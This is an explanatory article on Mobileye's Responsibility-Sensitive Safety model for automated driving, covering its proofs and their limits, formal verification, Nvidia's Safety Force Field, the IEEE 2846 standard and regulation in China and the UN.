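Replacing the general worst case with information about a specific vehicle is dangerous. An automated car might recognise that the lorry ahead is heavily loaded and has poor brakes, and so follow it more closely. This would be a natural step for a company whose cars annoy other drivers by hanging back, but the formula would then be used outside the conditions of its proof.

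### Ice, slopes and bends

The guaranteed braking rate depends on the road as well as the car. The braking force cannot exceed the maximum friction between tyres and road, which is the coefficient of friction multiplied by the force pressing the car onto the surface. On a downhill slope, that pressing force is smaller and gravity pulls the car forward. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a 10% downhill slope cancels the braking. The car then keeps its speed however hard it brakes, and no following distance gives it enough room to stop.

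Bends use up grip too. Suppose a wet road can supply 5 m/s² of acceleration in total, and a bend requires 4 m/s². Because braking and turning act at right angles, 3 m/s² remains for braking. That is less than the 4 m/s² the cautious settings guarantee, even though nothing on the car has failed.

Koopman and colleagues also list ordinary reasons why a car might brake worse than its specification, including hot brakes, cold tyres, worn tread and a splash from a puddle. Braking depends on the grip under each tyre, so measuring the road's average grip doesn't solve the problem. The front car may brake on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

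Setting every parameter to its worst value would restore the guarantee in many of these cases, but it would require very long following distances. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a car on ice behind one on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The car would have to keep that gap even on a dry summer day, which nobody would tolerate. Using probabilities in the formula would shorten the distances, but Koopman and colleagues reject that because it would lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

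One proposal is to divide the ODD into many micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits on conditions such as grip and slope. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway, and a much coarser one might cover any hill with patches of ice. Engineers would calculate the worst-case distance within each micro-ODD and check it on a test track. The car would switch between micro-ODDs as conditions changed and would normally stop if none applied. A company could start with a very cautious car, limited in many places to 20 km/h, and allow faster driving as its engineers validated more micro-ODDs.

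The switching would use prior expectations as well as measurements. When the temperature is near freezing, the car should treat a bridge as icy before its sensors detect any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should drive as though a child will follow it.

Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty around, and to a large extent it does. The proof holds inside each piece, but the car may choose the wrong one, and they left the mathematics of choosing for later work. The car must also choose early. In one of their examples, a car descends a dry road into a steep valley and meets ice halfway down, when it is too late to lengthen the gap. Still, engineers can use weather records and road tests to study whether a bridge could be icy, which is much easier than investigating whether a car is safe.

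### What the car thinks it sees

The formula assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct, so any measurement error affects its result. In the cautious example, if the car overestimates the front car's speed by 5%, it calculates a safe distance of 97 m instead of 102.75 m. A company can add a margin for an error of that size, but a margin doesn't help if the software fails to detect the front car.

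Even good sensors are noisy, so any run of readings has a small chance of being badly wrong. Taking more readings lowers that chance, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car has time to take enough to get below one failure in a billion hours, the kind of rate Mobileye wants. Hasuo describes several attempts to account for uncertainty, such as rules that tolerate limited measurement errors, confidence scores from the neural network, and checks for disagreement between different kinds of sensor. IEEE 2846, a later standard that took up ideas from RSS, does not cover perception errors.

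### What computers have checked

The Mobileye paper gives its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where a missing assumption is easy to overlook. Two academic groups have since rewritten parts of RSS in formal logic, which requires every assumption to be stated.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, two cars may choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and must make the proper response when it isn't. They proved that the cars never collide, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. The key to the same-direction proof was that, at every moment of the drive, the rear car could stop before the place where the front car would stop.

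The safe distance is also provably the smallest possible under the model's assumptions. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour within the assumed limits leads to a crash. A company that wants its cars to follow more closely therefore has to change the assumed values or let the car do something other than brake, such as swerve.

Strauss and Mitsch state the condition on braking rates explicitly, and they assume that a car stops before it reverses direction. The second assumption is harmless for motion along the road but fails for sideways motion, since a car can drift left and then right without pausing. They left sideways motion for future work, so their proof doesn't cover cut-ins. It doesn't cover tyre friction either, which would need harder mathematics. They also translated controllers from the model into Python in a way that preserves the guarantee, assuming the computer's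 rounded numbers behave like exact ones.

The other group centers on Hasuo at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) and is publicly funded. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) builds on Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving that programs work. In that logic, one shows that if a condition is true before a program runs, another is true when it ends. The paper adds equations of motion and a condition that must hold the whole time. In an RSS rule, the safe distance is the starting condition, the proper response is the program, and the absence of a collision is the condition that must hold throughout.

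The condition at the end allowed Hasuo and colleagues to add a destination, which the original rules lacked. Suppose an automated car has to leave the motorway lanes and stop at a particular point on the shoulder, perhaps because it is about to leave its ODD. The original rules would keep it from hitting anyone, but it could obey them all and never reach the shoulder. Their extension, goal-aware RSS, guarantees both that the car will not hit anyone and that it will reach the stopping point. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the method, which divides the journey into stages, such as each change of lane, and works backwards from the stop to find what must be true at the start of each.

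The stronger guarantee required a stronger assumption, that the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. Real drivers don't, so Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues added a fallback in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023). If another car changes speed, the automated car returns to the original RSS rule and gives up its guarantee of reaching the shoulder. They proved that, with this fallback, the car reaches the shoulder when the other cars' speeds stay constant and avoids collisions when they don't, within the limits of the original rule.

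Junctions were harder, because either car may arrive first and each may react to the other. Haydon and colleagues studied a car turning across oncoming traffic at a green light and wrote software that works out when braking to a stop is safe. They simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight behaviours for the oncoming car, for a total of 23,328 runs. The software's safety condition held in 2,296 starting states, and none of those led to a crash. Of the other 620, 558 led to a crash in at least one run and 62 did not, so the condition was seldom too strict.

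The simulation used the same assumptions as the proof. There were only two cars, both kept to their lanes, and the oncoming driver braked on seeing the other car in the way. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the rule isn't overcautious, but it provides little evidence about inattentive drivers. Haydon and colleagues also cite a case in which the simulated autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at an intersection while using a published software library of RSS rules. They explain that the library essentially applied the rule for following another car, which doesn't fit an intersection.

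This shows why every kind of situation needs a proved rule. Hasuo accepts that the list of situations is enormous, but argues that each proof, once done, lasts, so coverage can only grow. Meanwhile, a company can let RSS restrain the planner wherever a proved rule exists and rely on the planner alone elsewhere. That is a sensible way to build a car, but the theorem covers only the situations that have a proved rule.

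### Fitting the rules to traffic

A car can satisfy RSS and still be a nuisance. How freely it can drive without breaking its safety rules, which researchers call permissiveness, depends almost entirely on the values chosen for the RSS parameters. One way to choose these values is to look at how people drive. Xu, Wang and Wu tested the car-following rule against recordings of ordinary people on ordinary trips (naturalistic driving data). The sample values that Hasuo quotes come from their work.

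Another approach is to measure the effect on traffic. Koopman and colleagues cite a freeway simulation by Mattas and others that compared RSS with human drivers at various settings. The simple calculations in the table show why the settings matter. They assume a lane full of 5 m cars, all travelling at the same speed and keeping exactly the RSS distance.

| Settings | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per hour at 30 m/s | Most cars per hour at any speed |
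|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 103 m | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Sample values quoted by Hasuo | 70 m | 1,440 | 2,270 |
| Brisk | 39 m | 2,450 | 2,700 |

A busy motorway lane of human drivers carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour. A lane of RSS cars on the cautious settings could not carry that many at any speed, and would come closest at about 37 km/h. On the brisk settings, it could carry more than the human-driven lane. These are upper limits for a lane containing only RSS cars, and mixed traffic would behave differently.

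Faster computers don't bring the gap down to normal motorway spacing. Hasuo's sample values differ from the cautious ones only in the response time, yet at 30 m/s the gap is still 70 m. About 56 m of that comes from assuming that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear car guarantees. To reach normal spacing, a company has to guarantee harder braking from its own car, which makes passengers less comfortable, or assume gentler braking by everyone else, which weakens the guarantee.

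### Mobileye's test on American crashes

Mobileye tried to show that RSS assigns blame as a human would. Its paper *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* covers 37 situations that lead to crashes. NHTSA had compiled them from 2004 data, and they represent about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. For each situation, Mobileye asks which driver failed to make the proper response and whether a human would blame the same driver.

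The 99.4% figure describes NHTSA's list and doesn't measure how many crashes RSS would prevent. Mobileye left out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, since RSS concerns encounters between road users. It discusses about 14 situations, many of them in groups. When a car hits a slower one ahead, the rear driver is to blame. When a car drifts out of its lane into another, the drifting driver is to blame unless the two were approaching head-on with enough room for both to stop. These verdicts are mostly what one would expect, but Mobileye reached them by argument and compared them with its own idea of common sense. It didn't simulate the crashes, ask a panel of drivers or look up what police and courts had decided.

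The exercise also includes a case that undermines its main claim. A car rolls out past a stop sign, and a car with right of way is far enough away to stop but doesn't. Under RSS, the driver with right of way is to blame, and the one who rolled out may bear no responsibility. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame both drivers, but replies that an automated car is never blameless under RSS when people would blame it, because an automated car with right of way will always give way if it can.

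That reply doesn't address cases where the automated car is the one rolling past the stop sign. Under RSS, the car can be blameless even though most people would hold it at least partly to blame. Mobileye presents this as an advantage because the car can merge "in an assertive, yet safe, manner."

### Can a formula settle negligence?

The stop-sign case raises a broader legal objection that the RSS formula leaves out some circumstances a court would consider. Negligence is a breach of the duty of care, and courts judge it after the event in light of all the circumstances. These could include that the driver ahead had been swerving for a mile, or that a school had just let out. Courts can also divide fault between the parties, while RSS mainly identifies who broke a rule.

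Following an accepted practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings, even though most of the trade did not use them. By the same reasoning, a court could find that every company in an industry had been careless in choosing its numbers for RSS. If a car braked at its guaranteed 4 m/s² and hit someone, a jury would want to know whether it could have braked at 8 m/s².

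Hasuo replies more convincingly that nobody can currently say how far companies' liability extends, and that this may be holding back the technology. A car's records can show whether it kept the required distance and responded in time, far more precisely than a driver's memory can. He calls compliance with the rules strong evidence of responsible behaviour. An automated car also needs a definition of safe driving before a court provides one. If industry and regulators agreed on the numbers in the rules, as Mobileye wants, the rules would seem more like a shared standard, such as a speed limit, than one company's opinion.

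RSS seems useful to a court as evidence, particularly if a public body has set its parameters. But Mobileye goes too far when it describes the result as a "clear determination" of responsibility. A company can be negligent even if its car follows the formula, just as a driver can be negligent while keeping to the speed limit.

### The dispute over "provable safety"

In 2024, RSS became a test case in an argument about AI safety proofs. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits, but critics doubt that such proofs can work outside software. David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, offered self-driving cars as a counterexample to the critics' view. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety, and Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, both objected, for different reasons.

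Manheim proposed a simple checker that would apply the RSS rules to every command from the learned driving software. It would rely on a small operating system, which programmers can already prove free of certain faults, and on sensors whose failure rates engineers can estimate. Like Mobileye, he used "safe" to mean only that the car should not cause accidents. He also argued that a partial guarantee is worth having, just as it is useful to prove that a program has no exploitable bugs even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

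Habryka rejected Manheim's claim that, if others followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. He argued that the road may also be slipperier than the car estimates, the software may misread the layout of the lanes, or an obstruction may force the car off the road. A car could also drive recklessly among pedestrians and still satisfy the rules if its assumptions about the pedestrians were wrong. He accepted that the proofs were valid for a very simplified world, but argued that the whole difficulty is getting from that world to the real one, and that an example meant to show that proofs work in the physical world has to address that difficulty.

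Habryka was right about the sentence itself. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians and acts of God. The findings on ice and braking also support Habryka, since they show that a crash can happen even when the sensors are correct and the driver ahead obeys the law. But he was wrong to say at first that RSS ignored pedestrians. The Mobileye paper has rules for them, though he still found its treatment cursory.

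Dietterich's objection would apply even to a much better model of driving. A car can act cautiously when its uncertainty is high, but it also has to detect when it meets something unlike anything in its training. Companies keep selling new kinds of scooter, and animals and toddlers move in ways that nobody has fully catalogued. To recognise these as new, the system needs an internal representation that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee one. He also pointed out that maintaining safety after the proof requires someone to watch for near misses and correct the design, and companies tend to cut the budget for that work.

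Another participant expected the checker either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to let through commands that nobody could prove safe. The lane figures above show that the first worry is realistic on cautious settings. The brisk settings avoid this problem only by relying on harder braking and a faster response.

Dietterich suggested calling the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed his title. By that measure, the fallback that Eberhart and colleagues proved is progress, because the car no longer relies on neighbouring cars holding a constant speed to avoid hitting them. Micro-ODDs are harder to judge, because they replace one broad assumption about the road with many narrow ones and add the assumption that the car can tell which of them applies.

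## Nvidia's Safety Force Field and the IEEE 2846 standard

In March 2019, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Safety Force Field (SFF), the first serious competitor to RSS. Like RSS, SFF checks the planner's commands against a rule, and its designers offer a proof that nobody collides if everyone obeys the rule. Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying RSS. Ten months later, engineers from Nvidia and from Mobileye's owner, Intel, joined a new committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also publishes standards. Intel had announced that the committee would write a formal model of safe driving, but the standard it published in 2022, IEEE 2846, doesn't prescribe one.

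### Claiming space and time

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) begins with a car driving towards a wall. The car's safety procedure in this case is to brake firmly until it stops. The car may drive in any way until the last moment at which this procedure would still stop it short of the wall, and then it must brake.

Traffic is harder because the other cars move too. SFF therefore gives each car two braking schedules: the safety procedure, which is the least braking the car must deliver once there is danger, and maximum braking, which should match what is physically possible. On a graph of position against time, each schedule traces a path, and the car could end up anywhere between the two. Nistér and colleagues call this region the car's claimed set. When steering is included, the claimed set becomes a volume extending ahead of the car, and it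 gets longer as the car speeds up.

The rule requires road users to carry out their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. While a car brakes at a rate between its two schedules, its claimed set can't grow, because the car only moves through space it has already claimed. If two cars start their safety procedures just before their sets touch, the sets stay apart until both cars have stopped, and so do the cars, because each is always inside its own set.

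The words "at least as good" matter because braking sometimes doesn't help, such as when another car is close behind. SFF handles this with a number called the safety potential, which is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. It can be calculated by adding up how long each car would still have been moving after the sets first met, which roughly indicates how violent the crash would be. The software tries small changes in steering and braking, and allows those that improve the number at least as much as the safety procedure would. By the chain rule of calculus, the change in the potential is the sum of a part due to each car's motion, so a car can do its share without predicting what the other driver will do.

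Nvidia uses SFF as a supervisor. According to Ng in *DRIVE Labs*, it can overrule either a human driver or an automated planner, and then picks the safe combination of braking and steering closest to the original command. The proof holds only if everyone complies and perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins. The earlier objections to RSS about ice, bends and undetected cars therefore also apply to SFF.

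### The two models on the same road

In the earlier worked example, both cars travel at 30 m/s. The rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s² and the front car at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car would need 112.5 m to stop and the front car 56.25 m, so their claimed sets touch when the gap falls to the difference, 56.25 m. On the cautious settings, RSS requires 102.75 m. The whole difference between the two models' results comes from the response time, since the RSS formula also gives 56.25 m when that time is zero.

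Nistér and colleagues deliberately left reaction time out of the rule. They argue that a standard should govern what an outsider can observe, such as when a car starts to brake, and that a car with slow electronics has to decide sooner. Each company adds its own margin. If the rear car holds its speed during a one-second delay, the gap becomes 86.25 m. If it might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, as RSS assumes, the gap is 102.75 m. NVIDIA's *dwx safetyforcefield sample*, a demonstration program for developers, includes an option that enlarges the claimed sets to allow for such delays.

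For ordinary car-following, RSS and SFF use the same inequality but put the delay in a different place. SFF has the advantage of comparing the cars at every moment, so it detects the mid-braking collision that Koopman and colleagues found and gives the correct gap of 12.5 m without a second formula.

The models differ more when a car cuts in. The basic RSS rule constrains only the car moving across, while SFF constrains both. The car cutting in must stop moving across, though it may accelerate, and the car behind must brake and may also steer away. The fifth RSS rule narrows this difference in practice, because it requires the car behind to avoid the crash if it can. But RSS also assigns responsibility for a crash, which SFF doesn't try to do. Nistér and colleagues put right of way in a separate layer of software, so that avoiding a collision never depends on reading a traffic light correctly.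 As a result, a car can satisfy SFF even if it stops in the middle of a junction and blocks all other traffic.

Nvidia's best argument against RSS concerns traffic jams. Suppose a car noses diagonally into a slow, packed lane. Its front corner is already in the lane while its tail is still alongside the car it is merging in front of. The two cars overlap when measured both along the road and across it, even though they aren't touching, because one is at an angle. A rule that needs a safe distance in at least one of those directions will forbid the manoeuvre whatever numbers a company puts into it. SFF checks the actual shapes of the cars, so it can allow the move. Ng concedes that this takes more computing power than treating the two directions separately. Nvidia runs SFF on graphics processors, which it sells.

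SFF can choose to swerve, while the usual RSS response to a car ahead is to brake, but RSS is easy to extend to swerving. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) did this in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* and proved that cars keeping the new distances are safe. At higher speeds, those distances are shorter than the ones for braking alone.

### "A close replica"

A week after Nvidia's announcement, Shashua (2019), in *Innovation Requires Originality*, called SFF an inferior "close replica" of RSS. By his account, Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and then backed out.

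The longer version, Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), matches RSS terms with SFF terms. For example, it pairs the proper response in RSS with the safety procedure in SFF, and the danger threshold with a "critical moment". Only some of the pairs are convincing. Mobileye matches its safe distances along and across the road with "SFF in One Dimension" and "SFF in Higher Dimensions", which are section headings in Nvidia's paper. SFF has no separate sideways distance, which is why it can handle the traffic jam.

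Mobileye also complained that Nvidia never properly specified the safety procedure, apart from one example that Mobileye considered too simple to be useful. The complaint has some merit, because Nistér and colleagues describe several options for steering, such as going straight or following the lane, without choosing one. But it is hard to reconcile with Mobileye's claim that Nvidia's model is a copy, since the safety procedure is the most important part of the model.

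Nvidia's engineers had almost certainly read the RSS paper. Their own paper has a section headed "Right of Way is Given, Not Taken", which is the third RSS rule word for word, and they quote the phrase with approval without mentioning Mobileye. They also use the same example, a car boxed in on all sides, to show that absolute safety is impossible. Much of the remaining overlap is in stopping distances, which any engineer working on the problem would have to use. Nistér and colleagues cite a formal Nvidia paper on SFF that they date to 2017, the year RSS appeared, so the dates don't show who had which idea first. It is fair to call SFF a "close replica" of RSS in its treatment of car-following, but wrong to say the same of its geometry.

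Nvidia declined to comment that day, according to Globes' *Shashua* (2019). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. Baumer (2019) reports in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* that Huang expressed great respect for Shashua but said "he is wrong in this matter." Huang said both companies used mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but in different ways. He added that the industry should open up the technology and encourage new ideas rather than try to stop them.

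### Open to read, and patented

That last remark was presumably aimed at the end of the editorial. Shashua had written that Mobileye published RSS in full because the safety of automated vehicles "should not be proprietary". He also wrote that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS.

These statements are compatible only if "not proprietary" means that anyone may read the rules. Mobileye began filing for patents before it published. The European Patent Office's record for *Navigational System with Imposed Liability Constraints* (2019) gives an earliest priority date of 23 December 2016, eight months before the RSS paper appeared. In the United States, Mobileye obtained two patents titled *Navigation based on liability constraints* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2021; Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and Shammah, 2022). The inventors are the three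 people who wrote the RSS paper. A further application, Adelman, Cohen and colleagues' *Navigation With A Safe Longitudinal Distance* (2021), concerns the distance to an oncoming vehicle. The scope of the patents depends on their detailed claims, and a court would decide it in a dispute.

A patent complicates turning a private formula into an industry standard, because every company that follows the standard might owe the patent holder money. IEEE deals with this through letters of assurance, in which a patent holder states whether it will license its patents and on what terms. IEEE (2007) limits these letters to essential claims, which nobody can avoid using while following the standard. The IEEE (2020) agenda for the committee's first meeting included a call for patents. The public documents listed on the committee's IEEE site include no letter from Intel or Mobileye, but either company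 may still have sent one.

A letter covering IEEE 2846 would probably have made little difference. The standard doesn't require the RSS formulas, so a company can probably comply without using the patents. For the same reason, the letter would be of little help to a company that wanted to build RSS itself into its cars.

### How a formal model became a list of assumptions

The original plan was much more ambitious. Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019) described the planned standard as a mathematical model of driving decisions that engineers could formally verify and local governments could adjust, with a test method and tools to check whether a vehicle conformed. Intel's Jack Weast, who had worked with Koopman on the physics of RSS, would chair the group, and Intel would contribute RSS as the starting point. IEEE expected to publish a first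 version within a year.

Nvidia was involved from the beginning. In Intel's announcement, Riccardo Mariani, then a vice president at both Nvidia and IEEE's Computer Society, welcomed the project as a basis for multiple "open, formal models".

The group first met on 30 January 2020 at Intel's campus in San Jose. The minutes (IEEE, 2020) list nine organisations that committed to take part, including Nvidia, Baidu and Qualcomm, and record Waymo as undecided. By June Waymo had joined, and the group had elected Waymo's Qi Hommes as vice chair and Uber's Kevin Gay as secretary.

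In the same few months, the group rewrote and resubmitted its project authorisation, the document that sets out what an IEEE committee may write. Under the new scope in the status report from IEEE (2020), the standard would describe a minimum set of assumptions about traffic and identify ways to verify that a model used them. It would include a formal model only as a single example. In a July 2020 talk, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, Weast still included the example and listed the models that members had contributed as RSS, SFF, "Rulebook and more". (Rulebooks rank driving rules by priority, so that a car forced to break one breaks the least important.) By the end of the year, the draft that IEEE (2021) describes had three main sections, and the example model wasn't one of them.

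The group recorded these changes without giving a reason, but they probably came about because each member organisation had one vote and several had safety models of their own. Nvidia had little reason to vote for a patented formula from a company that had just accused it of copying. All the models, however, needed assumptions about other road users. This fits Weast's account in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, where he told Fierce Electronics that the companies had found they had the same need and had standardised the assumptions "we can all share".

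The group also had a technical reason for caution. It had listed the attributes that good safety models share, but admitted that the list might not suit models based on machine learning. A standard built around one formal model would have fitted some members' cars much better than others.

Some of RSS remains in the advisory part of the standard. The common attributes there include defining a hazardous situation, defining "proper responses" and distinguishing the initiator of a danger from the responder, all of which could describe RSS. IEEE also published a white paper in February 2023 on how several formal models use the standard's assumptions. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* described RSS as having advanced into IEEE's standards work, which was true of the starting point but poorly describes what a company must now do to comply.

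### What a developer has to assume

IEEE (2022) published the finished standard on 22 April 2022. For each of a set of common traffic situations, its binding part lists the kinds of movement other road users might make that a safety model has to take into account.

The group worked these out by asking, for every type of road user in every situation, whether each aspect of its motion, such as speed, acceleration, braking or direction, could make a collision more likely. For example, a pedestrian's sideways speed matters when a car drives past because the pedestrian could move into the car's path. The developer must assume a limit for each aspect of motion that matters. That limit should reflect "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate.

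An overview from IEEE (2022), presented that January, goes through seven situations. The table gives examples of the limits in each.

| Situation | What the developer must put a limit on |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | How hard it might brake |
| Driving beside another road user | Its sideways speed and acceleration, and its response time |
| Driving with one road user ahead and another behind | For the one behind, how fast it might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how slowly it might respond |
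| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Speed, how quickly they might change direction, and response time |
| Meeting oncoming traffic, for instance while overtaking | Acceleration, weakest braking, and how far it might wander within its lane |
| Junction with a clear view | Hardest and weakest braking, how quickly it might turn, and response time |
| Junction with a blocked view | For anyone who may be hidden, acceleration along and across the road, braking, and how quickly they might turn |

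This is useful as a checklist. A company that had considered the car in front but forgotten the one behind could use it to find the omission. It also gives a regulator a list of questions to ask.

IEEE 2846 suggests seven ways to check that a model uses the assumptions, from formal proof to driving on public roads, but it sets no pass or fail criteria for any situation, so it is not a test of whether a car drives safely. IEEE's page for the working group states that errors in perception and prediction are out of scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The 2016 bus collision began with a wrong prediction. Under IEEE 2846, Google would have had to assume some limit on the bus's behaviour, but the standard would not have specified the limit or what the car should do about it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated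 Driving* (2024) adds that the standard does not specify how a car's operational design domain should change the assumptions.

The group made a bolder claim in its own publicity, a January 2022 overview that compares IEEE 2846 with the other standards in the field, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The overview concludes that only IEEE 2846 provides "a framework for acceptable risk", which is hard to reconcile with the absence of any risk threshold in the standard.

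### The missing numbers

The standard gives every limit as a symbol. For example, a developer has to assume that the car in front brakes no harder than β_max, but chooses the value of β_max. Weast called the result a "minimum bar", but the standard only lists the topics that a developer's assumptions must cover.

To help with the choice, the group published a companion paper, IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), which collects values from 30 technical documents. The values vary widely. For pedestrians, one source gives an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals, and another gives a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers. The highest figure for someone running is 12.4 m/s, about as fast as any human has ever sprinted. A person standing 3 m from a car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at the lowest of these speeds and in a quarter of a second at the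 highest. A car designed around the highest speed could hardly move in a town, while one designed around the lowest could drive past a bus stop normally.

Parameter values can also come from measuring local traffic. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and more than 7,000 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They took the most extreme value observed for each movement. The hardest braking by any vehicle with a car behind it was about 2 m/s².

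The campus figure of 2 m/s² is an accurate record of a few quiet hours, but it would be a terrible assumption for a safety model. For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, the speed limit there, RSS requires a gap of about 34 m with the cautious settings and a limit of 8 m/s² on the front car's braking. With a limit of 2 m/s², the original formula gives zero, and even the corrected version from Koopman and colleagues gives only about 6 m, or less than half a second of travel. An assessor could use the definition to object that harder braking plainly happens at a "measurable rate", but the definition doesn't specify the right limit.

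IEEE 2846 doesn't contain single numbers that an inspector can check, but regulators can supply them. The January 2022 overview cites a German regulation that lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the cautious settings, that figure would lengthen the gap at 30 m/s from 103 m to 114 m. The overview also cites a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which treats any demand for the car itself to brake at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The group believed that these were the only such assumptions in any regulation at the time.

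The group is not entirely to blame for this. Sensible limits differ between a German motorway and an Indian city street, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to set the main values. A committee made up largely of companies that would have to meet the limits was also a doubtful choice to set them. Still, this leaves the hardest decision to each company, as in 2017, unless a government steps in.

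### The amendment, the guide and the members who left

Weast stepped down as chair in 2022 after taking a new job at Intel. By January 2023 Kevin Gay of Uber was chair, with officers from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to IEEE (2023), the group had two new projects and expected to finish both in early 2024.

One became IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 as a guide to using the standard. It explains how to identify which situations and assumptions apply, update the assumptions as a situation develops, and find values for them. A company can then check its choices by running its safety model and comparing the results with a performance target. This partly fills the gap, since a company that follows the guide has to give reasons for its numbers. But the guide is a recommended practice, the company chooses the target, and IEEE repeats the warning that compliance doesn't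 guarantee safety.

The other project, the amendment IEEE 2846a-2025, adds lane changes, merging lanes and more types of road user. It also explains how to combine simple situations into complicated ones. According to the group's scope, the amendment doesn't prescribe how an automated car should behave in any of these situations. The approved draft went on sale in May 2026, more than two years after the original target, with the formal edition due that summer.

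The group had about 30 members when it finished the standard, but has since become much smaller. In May 2026 IEEE (2026) listed eight voting companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Intel and Mobileye were not among them. Francesca Favaro of Waymo was interim chair. The group had finished both its projects and was inviting proposals for new ones at a workshop in San Diego on 30 July.

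## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in regulation, testing and vehicles

Mobileye's lists of organisations that back RSS include a Chinese industry alliance, the technology company Baidu, the parts supplier Valeo, the American think tank RAND and a research institute in Arizona. Of these, only the Chinese alliance turned RSS into a standard, and that standard is voluntary. When UN regulators revised their first regulation on automated driving, they received a proposal for RSS but instead added a model by the European Commission's researchers.

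### A voluntary standard in China

Intel (2019) announced in January that the China ITS Industry Alliance, an intelligent transport industry body, had agreed to base a standard on RSS. The finished standard, 0116-2019, is titled "Technical Requirement of Safety Assurance of AV Decision Making" in English. According to Mobileye, it uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. Mobileye's *Engines Powering L2+ to L4* (2020), the slides for a talk at the CES trade show, gives March 2020 as the date the standard would take effect and says it contains the first proposed set of values for the RSS parameters. If so, the Chinese group had already tried to set the values that the IEEE committee later left to each company.

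Mobileye overstates the authority of the China ITS Industry Alliance. The company calls it the standards body for the world's largest passenger vehicle market, and in its RSS fact sheet places it under China's transport ministry. But Chinese law distinguishes five kinds of standard, and only national standards with a plain "GB" number are mandatory. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, alliances and associations issue "group standards", which their members agree to adopt and others may ignore. A group standard becomes binding only if a permit, contract or government order requires it. Standard 0116-2019 appears to belong to the same series as the alliance's *Technical qualification and evaluation method for autonomous vehicle road test* (2023), which has "group standard" printed on its cover.

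Approval of a Level 3 or Level 4 car in China will soon depend on GB 44721-2026, the first mandatory national standard for such systems. It came out on 30 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, and requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and a file of safety evidence, then run confirmation tests on a track, on roads and in simulation. Those tests follow three national standards, which do not include the alliance's RSS text.

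RSS was also meant to settle who is responsible for a crash, and China has taken a different approach here too. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide compensation for automated-driving crashes under the Civil Code and the traffic law. If the cause is unclear, judges can order the manufacturer to hand over the car's driving records. A draft revision of the traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, unless the company could prove that the system was not involved in them.

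### When a UN regulation excuses a crash

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature at first limited to motorways and speeds up to 60 km/h. Its drafters, like Mobileye, had to distinguish the crashes a car must avoid from those it cannot avoid.

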